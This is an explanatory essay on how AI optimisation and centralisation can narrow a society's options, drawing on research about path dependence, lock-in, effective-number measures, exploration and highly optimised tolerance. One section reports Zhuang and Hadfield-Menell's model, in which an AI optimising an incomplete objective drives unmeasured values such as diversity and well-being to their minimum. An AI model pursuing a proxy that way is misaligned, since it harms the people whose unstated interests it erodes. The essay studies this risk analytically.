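# How AI-driven optimisation and centralisation could narrow the paths open to society

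## What does it mean for the future to lose viable paths?

Firms and governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to find the cheapest, fastest or highest-scoring way of doing a job, and much of that AI runs on chips, data centres and models that a few firms own. Economists, historians and AI researchers have long studied, mostly separately, how early choices and concentrated ownership limit what a society can do later. Their work all bears on whether AI is reducing the number of futures that people can still reach.

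Suppose a city has twelve hospitals, each with its own booking office for operating theatres, beds and staff. Five local software companies sell to these offices, and every office keeps a paper procedure for days when the computers fail. The city then buys one AI scheduling system for all twelve hospitals. Patients go to whichever hospital has a free theatre, waiting times drop, and the city saves money. The five local companies lose their customers and close. The clerks who knew the paper procedure retire or move to other work, and nobody trains replacements. Eight years later the vendor doubles its price, and the council finds that almost none of its old alternatives are left.

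Everyone in this story acted reasonably. The city was engaged in *optimisation*, choosing the actions that do best on a stated measure, which a person, a firm or a machine can do. It measured waiting time and cost, and keeping an unused paper procedure improves neither. The purchase also brought *centralisation*, the movement of decisions, or of the assets they depend on, into fewer hands or fewer systems. Either can happen without the other. Twelve hospitals could each optimise their own rota with their own software, and a city could centralise all its bookings in a single badly run office.

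When the city gave up its booking office, it lost a *socio-technical system*, a combination of people, procedures, equipment and contracts that works only as a whole. The clerk who remembered which surgeon always overran was as much a part of it as the database. The council could probably buy another scheduling program within months, but rebuilding the clerks' knowledge would take years, and the hospitals would still have to treat patients during that time. The city's *switching cost* is everything it would lose or spend in moving to another option, including retraining and rebuilding.

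A *viable path* is a future course that a society could still take at a cost it could bear, with skills, suppliers and institutions that it still has or could rebuild. Before the purchase, the city had several such paths. It could have kept all five suppliers, settled on two, or bought the single system and continued to rehearse the paper procedure. *Path compression* is a fall in the number of viable paths, whether or not anyone notices or intends it. The phrase is a description, not the name of an established theory, and computer scientists use it for an unrelated technique. Viability also depends on what a society can afford. A rich city can bear a cost that would bankrupt a poor one, so the same purchase could end a path in one city but not in another.

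### Path dependence and lock-in

Economists have an older term, *path dependence*, for the way history limits choice. The outcome of a path-dependent process depends on the order of earlier events, so a different early history would have led elsewhere. Douglas Puffert, who has surveyed the subject, uses railway track as an example. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart because George Stephenson, engineer of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway (opened in 1830), had used that width on coal tramways near Newcastle. His rivals for the contract proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Stephenson's gauge is still in use, even though engineers have usually favoured a broader one and none of the original equipment remains in service.

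The economist Paul David listed three conditions that together hold a choice like this in place, and the hospitals meet all of them. First, the parts have to fit one another, as wheels fit track and theatre bookings fit bed bookings. Second, the common technique becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because trains can run onto a neighbour's line and patients can transfer between hospitals. Third, investment is hard to reverse, and David included people's training in this as well as equipment. This sunk investment creates the switching costs. Because the parts have to fit together, it is hard to spread those costs by switching one hospital at a time, since a hospital that leaves the shared system by itself loses access to the other eleven hospitals' beds.

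Severe path dependence is called *lock-in*, a term people use in more than one sense. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. He showed that chance events can commit an economy to one technology, which may not be the efficient one, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily dislodge it.

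Arthur's definition of lock-in suits technologies such as keyboards and reactors. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a better definition for the long-run course of a whole society. The paper examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a given human) would make extremely stable institutions feasible. It defines a feature of the world as locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and afterwards there is "a much smaller set of possibilities that have non-trivial probabilities". Its examples include human extinction and a future in which many independent groups set off to colonise space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

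A definition based on probabilities must specify whose probabilities it uses. Finnveden and colleagues use the forecast of a hyper-informed observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as random. No such observer exists, so anyone who claims that some feature of society is now locked in is guessing what that observer would forecast, and should be no more confident in the claim than in that guess.

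The philosopher William MacAskill adopts this definition in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He rejects the meaning that the word itself suggests, a state that society can enter but nobody can leave. A ruling party with a completely secure hold on a country could still call free elections. If it never will, the country's future is settled for practical purposes, yet it remains open by the "nobody can leave" test. MacAskill thinks situations like this, in which the powerful could change course but don't, are among the central cases the concept ought to cover.

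Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) describes lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that this leaves unclear for whom change is impossible. One has to specify which entities count and what options each has. That is difficult when somebody has built an entity to dislike the change, as with institutions that an AGI would enforce.

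Another possible definition is persistence. Formation Research, an organisation that studies the risks of lock-in, defines lock-in as a feature of the world staying stable for a long time. This is practical because a researcher can choose a feature, set error bounds and check whether the feature stays inside them. It also makes the Great Wall of China a case of lock-in, which the organisation accepts. MacAskill worries that a persistence test misses some cases. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, always changing but within a narrow range of possible courses. Or either the United States or China might become the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives, and that single event could shape the long run even if the form of government kept changing afterwards.

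The probability definition has weaknesses too. Finnveden and colleagues concede that it puts a society that rashly fixes somebody's current best guess in the same class as one that has reflected at length, remains open to argument and is unlikely to change its mind. MacAskill adds that no sharp line separates lock-in from other path dependence, because "notable" uncertainty and a "significant" reduction are matters of degree. The hospital case seems to support this. The chance that the city would be running some other system in thirty years fell when the council signed the contract, again when the last local supplier closed, and again when the last clerk retired, so it would be arbitrary to call any one of those dates the moment of lock-in.

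### Three ways a path closes

A path may become physically impossible. Extinction would make every human future impossible. On a smaller scale, a supplier to the hospitals might close and destroy the only copy of its source code, and no amount of money could recover that exact program. Such cases are the clearest, though they are probably the rarest in ordinary life.

More often, a path remains possible but becomes too expensive. Spain's track gauge differs from France's, and this difference has cost Spain more as its economy has merged into the European Union's. Spain could re-lay its track to match France's, but Puffert reports that an estimated cost of 5 billion US dollars has ruled this out.

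Whether switching to another path costs too much depends on who pays and under what rules. Until the middle of the twentieth century, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to the collieries. Puffert reports estimates by the historian Scott that larger modern wagons under the railways' control would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and given society a return of about 24 percent on the investment. Another historian, Van Vleck, defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found that few coal users gained from them. The railways kept the old wagons because regulations obliged them either to carry the collieries' wagons at set rates or to pay the owners heavy compensation, and because most of the savings would come only after a large part of the fleet had changed. The wagons were replaced quickly once the state nationalised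 both the railways and the collieries. A cost that closes a path may thus come more from property rights and regulation than from engineering, and a change in the law can reopen the path.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis doubt that much is lost in cases of this kind. If switching would cost more than it gains, they argue, staying put is the efficient choice. If switching would pay, someone with foresight can profit by organising it. This is a good reason not to call every old standard a mistake, but it is a weaker reply to a worry about viable paths. The council in year eight may be right to stay with its vendor, given what is left, and still have far fewer choices than it had at the start. Puffert points out that the well-known cases of path dependence typically involve imperfect foresight. A council signing its contract could hardly judge the value of options it would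 only come to want eight years later.

Finally, a path may close because nobody who can take it wants to. This is true of the secure ruling party, and of a mayor who could order every hospital to rehearse the paper procedure twice a year but never does. Strictly speaking, the path is still viable, since the skills and the money exist, but its probability has dropped to almost nothing. Lock-in can therefore happen without path compression. Conversely, a society may lose paths it was never likely to take, which would hardly change a forecast of its future. Over time, though, neglected paths tend to become harder to take, because skills decay when people stop using them. The city may be unable by year ten to take an option that the mayor merely neglected in year two.

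The remedy for a closed path depends on why it closed. Ord, as summarised by Formation Research, sorts permanent dystopias by who wants them. In an undesired dystopia, people dislike their world but cannot coordinate to change it. In an enforced one, a small group imposes its wishes on the rest. In a desired one, people want the world they have but are mistaken about how good it is. Making it easier to switch would help people in an undesired dystopia a great deal. It would do little against a group that can forcibly stop anyone from switching, and nothing for people who are content.

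### Counting the options that remain

Nobody can count the futures open to a society. A cruder quantity is within reach, the number of options that people are using now, weighted by how heavily they use each one. Political scientists needed such a figure for party systems, where a parliament with two large parties and eight tiny ones does not behave like a parliament with ten equal parties. Laakso and Taagepera (1979), in *The "Effective" Number of Parties*, supplied it. With *s* standing for each option's share, written as a fraction of the whole, the effective number is

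N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The sum in the denominator is the chance that two users picked at random, each from the full group, use the same option. If *n* options have equal shares, that chance is 1/*n*, so the effective number is *n*. As one option's share approaches 100%, the chance rises towards 1 and the effective number falls towards 1, however many small options remain.

| Shares of four suppliers | Sum of squared shares | Effective number |
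|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 | 3.3 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.52 | 1.9 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.94 | 1.1 |

All four markets have four suppliers, so a plain count would miss the difference between them. A guide from Trinity College Dublin explains that a party system with a score of 4.14 is as fragmented as one with 4.14 equal-sized parties, but warns against treating the score as the actual number of parties. Competition regulators use the same sum, which they call the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, but enter the shares as percentages, so a monopoly scores 10,000. The US Department of Justice's 2023 merger guidelines class a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, which corresponds to an effective number below about 5.6. Even a market with four equal suppliers, which scores 2,500, is highly concentrated by that standard.

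The effective number has two faults as a guide to viable paths. It leaves out options that nobody is using but somebody could revive. The paper procedure has a share of zero whether the staff rehearse it every year or forgot it long ago, so a city scores 1 with or without a working fallback. The number also counts suppliers as independent when they may not be. Four scheduling vendors with equal market shares give a score of 4, even if they all run their software on the same chip from the same manufacturer and a shortage of that chip would stop all of them at once. Calculating the number separately for software, cloud provider and chip partly fixes this, and in this example gives 4 for the software and 1 for the chip. There is no similar fix for unused options, so somebody has to check whether the staff still know the procedure.

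Losing paths is not bad in itself, since some of them lead to disaster. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that people might want some things, such as basic human rights, to hold predictably for a very long time. If one of the city's five old suppliers sold software that kept losing patients' allergy records, that company's closure left the city with one fewer path but made its patients safer.

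## How can a choice among many options settle on one?

On an island where cars have just arrived, drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose more or less at random. Once slightly more of them keep left, keeping left becomes safer, so more drivers do it, and soon everyone does. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) uses this example to show what happens under *increasing returns*, where an option becomes more attractive the more people have already adopted it. Even someone who knew every driver's preferences could not have predicted the winning side, because a dog running into the road on the first morning might have decided it. The winning side is also not guaranteed to be the better one.

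Technologies often have increasing returns because people learn by using them. Early customers find the faults, engineers fix them, and later customers get a better product. A scheduling program, for example, might improve with each hospital that installs it. Some technologies have diminishing returns instead. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use the best dam sites first.

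### Arthur's model, step by step

Arthur's 1989 article grew out of this earlier paper and uses the same model. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose one at a time, as their old equipment wears out, and each permanently adopts whichever technology benefits them more at that moment. Half the population, the R-types, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-types, prefer B. They choose in random order, so the next person is equally likely to be either type.

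Suppose R-types value A at 10 and B at 8, S-types value A at 8 and B at 10, and each earlier adoption of a technology adds 0.1 to what it pays the next person. If *a* people have already chosen A and *b* have chosen B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| R-type | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S-type | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

While *a* and *b* are close, everyone follows their own taste. An R-type does better with B only when 8 + 0.1*b* is greater than 10 + 0.1*a*, that is, when B leads by more than 20. At a lead of exactly 20, both technologies give an R-type the same return, and we can assume she sticks with A. Once B leads by 21, R-types choose B too. S-types already did, so every later arrival takes B and its lead can only grow. Likewise, if A gets 21 ahead, every later arrival takes A.

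Until one side gets that far, each arrival moves the lead up or down by one with equal probability, so the lead is a random walk. If the lead is *d*, the next arrival makes it either *d* + 1 or *d* − 1, and the average of their squares is *d*² + 1. The squared lead therefore grows by 1 per adoption on average. The walk stops when the squared lead reaches 21², or 441, so it lasts 441 adoptions on average.

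| Bonus per earlier adoption | Lead that ends the contest | Average number of adoptions to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | never ends |
| 0.05 | 41 | 1,681 |
| 0.1 | 21 | 441 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 121 |

Doubling the bonus from 0.1 to 0.2 halves the lead needed to outweigh a taste difference of 2, which cuts the average wait for lock-in to about a quarter. With no bonus there is no lock-in, because R-types always choose A and S-types always choose B. One technology may still get ahead by chance, but its lead grows much more slowly than the market. After 10,000 adoptions, a typical lead is around 100, which leaves the shares at about 50.5 and 49.5 percent.

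With the bonus at 0.1, A's chance of winning when it leads by *d* is (*d* + 21)/42. The same rule gives a gambler's chance of reaching a target before going broke, and *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the mathematics of the 1989 article, treats the lock-in odds as a case of this problem. If eleven of the first fifteen people happen to be R-types, A leads by 7 and has two chances in three of taking the whole market, although the population's tastes are still evenly split. At a lead of 20 its chance is 98 percent. A is certain to win once it leads by 21, but most of the uncertainty has gone before the market reaches that point.

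Market shares give little warning of this, so a regulator who waited for them to diverge would act after the outcome was settled. If B reaches its lead of 21 after 441 adoptions, 231 people have chosen B and 210 have chosen A, a split of 52 to 48 percent. The effective number of technologies, calculated with Laakso and Taagepera's formula, is still 2.0 to one decimal place.

Delay makes the result more expensive to reverse. When B leads by 21 adoptions, an R-type gains only 0.1 by choosing B over A, so a subsidy slightly larger than that would win her back. A hundred adoptions later, the subsidy would have to exceed 10.1, which is more than A was originally worth to her. Arthur warns that a government trying to keep both technologies in use has almost no margin for error, because a small subsidy does nothing and a large one drives out the other technology. If a temporary subsidy puts B 21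 adoptions ahead, B keeps the market after the subsidy ends. This is a simple case of hysteresis, in which a change persists after its cause is gone.

Increasing returns lock in a single winner only when the bonus from earlier adoptions is large enough to outweigh the differences between users. If only the first fifteen adoptions of each technology added to its payoff, B's payoff to an R-type would never exceed 9.5, so she would always choose A. Arthur gives a real example from cotton manufacturing, where two spinning machines, the ring and the mule, shared the market into the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could spin a wider range of cotton, so the better choice depended on what cotton a manufacturer could get.

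For simplicity, Arthur also assumed that nobody can wait for a technology to improve, that payoffs depend on past adoptions but not future ones, and that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to attract early customers. His critics later focused on what these assumptions leave out.

### The typewriter keyboard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gave economists their standard example. Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The machine's metal type arms jammed when a typist struck them in quick succession. They hit the underside of the paper carriage, so she could not see the damage until she lifted it. Sholes spent six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys to reduce the jams. In 1873 mechanics at Remington, the gunmaker, finished the layout now known as QWERTY.

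The QWERTY keyboard's early lead was tiny. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 typewriters that used it. Inventors had already found ways to print without the arms that jammed. Some of the new machines had the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words.

David thinks touch typing led the industry to settle on QWERTY. It appeared in the late 1880s, and from the start people taught it on Remington's QWERTY layout. Employers who bought QWERTY machines could hire trained typists, and typists who learned QWERTY could find work more easily. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while building new machines with a different key order was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. Between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY too, although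 engineers had by then largely solved the problem that had produced the layout.

David went further and said that the industry had settled on the "wrong system". He cited 1940s US Navy experiments with a keyboard that August Dvorak and a colleague had patented in 1932. According to those experiments, typists retrained on it worked so much faster that the gain repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. If that is correct, employers passed up an easy profit for decades.

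### Was anyone's mistake avoidable?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis reject this account. They had already disputed the keyboard evidence in a 1990 paper, and here they argue that economists use one term for three different claims. In *first-degree* path dependence, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when a boy parts his hair on the left and keeps doing so for life. In *second-degree* path dependence, people come to regret a choice, but nobody could have known better when they made it. In *third-degree* path dependence, a better option was known and feasible at the time, but people did not take it.

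In their view, only an avoidable error counts as a market failure. If the Navy figures are true, QWERTY would be such an error. They complain that writers prove that history matters, which hardly anyone denies, and then conclude that markets make avoidable mistakes. In the twelve-hospital case, the council's choice was reasonable but unlucky if nobody could have foreseen that the vendor would double its price. If an official had warned of this, and keeping a second supplier would have cost less than the risk, the council made an avoidable error.

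The distinction is useful, but Liebowitz and Margolis apply it strictly. They include the cost of organising a switch, so they don't count a standard that would be too expensive to leave as an avoidable error. This makes such errors rare almost by definition. Their three degrees also measure efficiency rather than the number of options left.

Liebowitz and Margolis make the same argument about a numerical example in Arthur's 1989 article. The first adopter gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, but B's payoff rises faster. Each person in turn chooses A, even though B would be better for everyone once more than thirty people used it (assuming that all users share the benefit of later adoptions). Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the outcome depends on what these people know. If they know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B. If nobody knows the payoffs, nobody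 could have avoided the error. If a few people know, they can make money by buying the rights to B and paying early users to adopt it. If each user's payoff instead stays fixed from the day of adoption, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 users the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on these payments, compared with 1,450 for the owner of A.

Foresight may not be enough, however. B is the better choice only if others choose it too, so a well-informed person who expects everyone else to pick A should also pick A. Arthur noted that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. Liebowitz and Margolis themselves accept that the outcome depends on what one assumes about expectations. A wealthy owner could draw people to B by subsidising it, but the market would then depend on a technology that one firm controls, which is itself a form of centralisation.

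Video recorders better support Liebowitz and Margolis's argument. Sony launched its Betamax in April 1975 with one-hour tapes and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, advertised at $1,000 with four hours of recording. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Liebowitz and Margolis found only trivial technical differences between the two formats, apart from the larger VHS cassette, which allowed longer recordings. Buyers wanted to record whole films and football games, and they switched to a format that could do so despite Sony's head start.

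### Running the same market more than once

Historians see each market play out only once, so they cannot tell how often a different keyboard layout would have won. Experimenters can run the same market several times, as Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) did with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. On their website, 14,341 participants could download music they had never heard before. Some participants chose without knowing what anyone else had chosen. Others were split among several parallel markets with the same songs, and saw what earlier participants in their own market had chosen.

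When participants could see what others had chosen, the hits became bigger and harder to predict. Stronger social influence increased both effects. Salganik and colleagues found that quality still mattered to some extent, as the best songs rarely did poorly. *Leading the Herd Astray* reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the popularity shown to participants so that unpopular songs appeared popular. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the reversal did not last across the market as a whole.

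Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan (2009) got a very different result when they tested competing platforms in a market where users want to be on the same platform as everyone else. They decided in advance which platform was inferior and how much of a head start it would have. According to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform in sixty runs, even when it started well ahead. Hossain and Morgan concluded that economists worry about this trap more than real markets warrant. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) uses that conclusion to defend the QWERTY keyboard.

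A follow-up suggests that conclusion is too strong. Heggedal and Helland (2012) first replicated the result, with subjects moving almost perfectly to the better platform even when the worse one began as a monopoly. Then they raised the payoffs for unstable combinations of choices, where at least one player would want to switch. This did not change which platform was better or which was safer, but subjects no longer coordinated successfully on the better one. People can coordinate on the better option, but whether they do may depend on details that seem irrelevant.

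The music and platform results probably differ because quality was easier to judge in the platform experiment. Someone choosing from a list of unknown songs knows little about their quality, so other people's downloads are useful evidence, and chance early downloads can mislead everyone who comes later. In the platform experiment, one option paid more, so subjects had reason to switch to it and to expect others to do the same. Chance should therefore matter most where buyers cannot easily judge what they are buying. A hospital, for example, can measure waiting times in the first month, but it may take years to find out how a vendor behaves once its rivals have gone.

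Neither experiment reproduces everything in Arthur's model or in David's history. A song does not get better when more people download it, and a listener can download several, so the music markets became unequal without reducing the choice to one song. No subject in either experiment had years of training or expensive equipment to abandon. The platform result is good evidence that a head start alone need not trap people, but we can infer little from it about a head start backed by a trained workforce.

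### How the range narrows inside an organisation

An investor can profit by rescuing a better technology only if there is a market for it. A hospital's internal procedures have no such market, so no outsider can make money by buying up a neglected procedure and reviving it. In *Organizational Path Dependence* (2009), Sydow, Schreyögg and Koch therefore developed a separate account of how organisations lose their freedom to choose, dividing the process into three phases.

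In the *preformation phase* the organisation has a broad choice, though its existing rules and habits already exclude some options. One decision, called a critical juncture, then sets off a self-reinforcing process. During the *formation phase* a dominant pattern emerges. Each repetition makes the original decision harder to reverse and the range of options shrinks, but the outcome is not yet certain. In the *lock-in phase* one pattern remains. Newcomers have to adopt it too, and the organisation can no longer take up a better alternative when one appears.

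The city's hospitals fit this sequence fairly well. Before the tender, the council could have chosen any of several arrangements its purchasing rules allowed. Signing the contract was the critical juncture. Over the following years, the hospitals retrained their staff and connected their records to the new system while the local suppliers closed, so a clerk who joined in year eight had no other system to learn.

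In Arthur's model, the bonus is purely a higher payoff and applies from the first adopter onwards. Sydow and colleagues think reinforcement inside an organisation may start later and have other causes. People avoid uncertainty, notice evidence that confirms what they believe, and protect their power. A manager whose authority depends on the scheduling system has a reason to extend it to more departments, even if those departments don't benefit.

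They also doubt that the trigger has to be small or accidental. They attribute VHS's victory to a deliberate agreement between Matsushita, the Japanese company behind the format, and the major Hollywood studios. (They describe Betamax as technically superior, which the history by Liebowitz and Margolis contradicts.) Even a deliberate first step does not determine the outcome, because the people who take it cannot foresee everything that will follow.

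The phases also affect when an organisation can act on what it knows. Arthur listed unpredictability, inflexibility and possible inefficiency as features of the whole process, but Sydow and colleagues point out that they occur at different times. The outcome is unpredictable at the beginning, while the organisation is still flexible, and the inefficiency tends to appear only after the flexibility has gone. In its first year, the council could have kept a second supplier for little money, but it had no price rise to justify the expense to taxpayers.

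## Why does optimisation remove alternatives?

A second software supplier would cost the city money every year, and in most years the city would get nothing for it. The same is true of rehearsing the paper procedure and keeping beds empty. These are all forms of *reserve*, meaning spare capacity and unused alternatives that add cost in normal times but allow a change of course later. Anyone searching a budget for savings will consider cutting the reserve early, because doing so causes no immediate harm. A city could lose its reserve this way even without increasing returns, that is, even if no technology improved with use.

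### What the measure leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who wants a machine to improve the world but can describe only part of what she cares about. The world has *L* attributes, and she wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the machine can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The machine's objective includes only *J* of the *L* attributes, and the machine keeps improving its score on that objective for as long as it can.

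Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its minimum in that state. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

The city scores its hospitals on waiting time and cost. If staff still spend one afternoon a year rehearsing the paper procedure, a hospital can improve its score by cancelling the rehearsal and using the time to treat more patients. The procedure can therefore disappear even if nobody dislikes it.

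Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the community's well-being, but the system's objective includes only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100, so each further point of any attribute uses more of the available resources than the last. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and nothing can fall below zero.

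| | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Machine's score | Value to the designer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The score rises throughout, while the value to the designer climbs to 20 and then drops below its starting level. A weak optimiser that stopped finding improvements halfway would have served her better than a strong one. Managers may therefore have used an incomplete measure for decades without much harm because they could not optimise for it very far. If they give the same measure to a more capable AI system, what it leaves out may start to matter.

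A second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm is certain. First, moving far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any level of value, the set of feasible states worth at least that much is compact.) Diminishing returns to each attribute are roughly enough for this. Second, some attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually pushes the world's value to the person below any given level.

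The second condition limits what the theorem implies for the hospitals. If the worst result of losing the paper procedure were a week of delays, shorter waits in every other week might be worth it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum is not always a mistake. In their model, everything also competes for the same resources, but in practice some reserve does not. A clerk who knows the paper procedure may also be the quickest to spot errors in the computer's list, so a measure that includes errors would protect her job.

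The theorem also assumes that the objective never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person gains if the machine holds constant every attribute the objective omits. She can also gain by repeatedly rewriting the objective around whatever she currently cares about most, provided that the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast she reacts. Rewriting does less to recover lost paths in practice than it does in the model, where an attribute that has fallen can rise again once the objective includes it. If the council added "knowledge of the paper procedure" to its targets in year eight, the clerks who knew the procedure would already have left.

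### Sticking with what has worked

Even with a complete measure, someone who has tried too few options will not know which scores best. *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) distinguishes *exploration*, the search for new possibilities, from *exploitation*, the refinement of what already works. An organisation needs both, but exploitation brings quicker and more certain returns, so an organisation that learns from its results tends to favour it. As the organisation gets better at the familiar method, any other method looks worse by comparison.

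Suppose a hospital can use either of two methods to decide the order of its surgical operations. Method A finishes the day's list on time on 50 percent of days, and method B on 60 percent. The hospital does not know these figures. It tries each method once and from then on always uses the one with the better record.

| First day with A | First day with B | Probability | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
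| Success | Failure | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The hospital never uses B again |
| Failure | Success | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | The hospital never uses A again |
| Success | Success | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | Both stay in contention for now |
| Failure | Failure | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 | The first to succeed stays in use |

In the top row, A's record will drift down towards 50 percent but can never reach zero, and B's record stays at zero because nobody tests it again. The hospital therefore has at least a 20 percent chance of abandoning B, the better method, for good. In the bottom row, if the hospital tosses a coin each day until one method succeeds, A succeeds first about 45 percent of the time, which adds 9 percentage points to that chance.

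If a hundred hospitals choose independently, each has at least a 0.3 chance of settling on B permanently, so the chance that none of them does is at most 0.7¹⁰⁰, less than one in a thousand trillion. B almost certainly survives somewhere, and the other hospitals could later copy it. If a single controller runs the two trials and chooses for all hundred, B disappears everywhere with a probability of at least 0.2. The expected number of hospitals using B is the same in both cases, but under central choice all hundred hospitals make the same mistakes together.

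A controller could do much better by running A in fifty hospitals and B in the other fifty on the first day. A would still come out ahead about 13 percent of the time, but B would almost certainly have some recorded successes, so the controller could return to B if A later did badly. The loss therefore comes from making one choice for everyone on little evidence, and central control can speed up learning if the controller deliberately runs different methods in different places.

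March's own model shows what happens to disagreement in an organisation. Fifty people hold beliefs about thirty statements, each either true or false, and the organisation has an official view on each statement. March calls these official views the code. People gradually adopt the code, while the code gradually shifts towards the majority view of the people whose beliefs are more accurate than it is. Eventually everyone agrees, though not necessarily on the truth. Across 80 simulated runs for each setting, the organisation's final beliefs were most accurate when the code adapted quickly to people who were slow to adopt it. Slow learners keep their own beliefs for longer, and some of those beliefs are correct.

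The people who preserve this variety gain little from it. Until the organisation reaches agreement, fast learners know more than slow learners, even though much of what they know came from the slow learners. March points out that nobody has an obvious personal reason to learn slowly while everyone else learns fast. A clerk who keeps her own way of scheduling operations may be useful to the hospital, but she will look less competent than a colleague who follows the software.

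March then gave each fact a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period. With a fixed staff, the organisation's knowledge rose at first, then fell until it was no better than guessing, because once everyone agreed, nobody had anything new to contribute. When each person had a 10 percent chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the organisation kept a moderate level of knowledge. The newcomers knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were less likely to repeat what the organisation already believed. New staff trained only on the official method would have helped much less.

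The model exaggerates the danger in one way. Nobody in it ever observes the facts directly, so disagreement among the staff is the only source of correction. Staff at a real hospital can see waiting times rise, but they cannot see how well an abandoned method would be doing now. March's result applies more strongly to judgements about abandoned methods.

### Tuning to expected conditions

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* models a forest on a square grid, where each cell is either empty or holds a tree. A spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire burns every tree connected to it through neighbouring cells. The yield is the average density of trees left after the fire. In a forest planted at random, yield rises with density up to a critical point. Beyond this point, most of the trees join into one cluster, so a single spark can destroy much of the forest.

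A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do far better. Carlson and Doyle started with an empty 32-by-32 grid and added trees one at a time, each where it would raise the expected yield most. This produced compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks, with yields above 0.9. The firebreaks were denser where sparks were more common.

*Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (Newman, Girvan and Farmer, 2002) solves a continuous version of the model exactly. In two dimensions, the best patch size is proportional to *p*^(−2/3), where *p* is the local likelihood of a spark, so the best patch is four times as large where sparks are eight times rarer. These sizes are sensible as long as the pattern of sparks stays the same. If sparks start to land in the region where they used to be rare, each fire there burns four times the area that a fire used to burn where sparks were common.

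Carlson and Doyle describe such systems as having *highly optimised tolerance*. These systems withstand the disturbances their designer planned for but are extremely sensitive to others. If sparks start to land evenly across a forest designed for concentrated ones, large fires become more likely than small ones, because sparks are more likely to hit larger patches. A single tree growing in a firebreak can let a fire spread to the next patch. Such small changes make little difference to a forest with randomly placed trees, though it does much worse under ordinary conditions.

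A forester can plant a given number of trees in a vast number of ways, but at high density only a tiny fraction of these arrangements give a good yield under the known pattern of sparks. To suit a different pattern, the forester would have to fell trees and replant. Similarly, an AI system that allocates hospital beds using five years of admissions data might keep spare beds in the wards that have filled up before and remove them from the rest. If a new disease fills the other wards, the hospital will have to rebuild capacity during an emergency.

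Carlson and Doyle warn that their model is "emphatically not meant to realistically represent any specific system", including real forests. Newman and colleagues note that the sizes of real forest fires follow a quite different distribution from the one the model predicts. The model shows that tuning can create fragility, but it cannot be used to estimate how fragile a particular hospital or power grid is.

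The same pattern can arise without a designer. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) simulates organisms that compete and mutate, and the successful ones develop similar barriers against common disturbances. *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* (Alderson and Doyle, 2010) argues that technological systems become complex mainly to be robust, and that this complexity can create new fragility.

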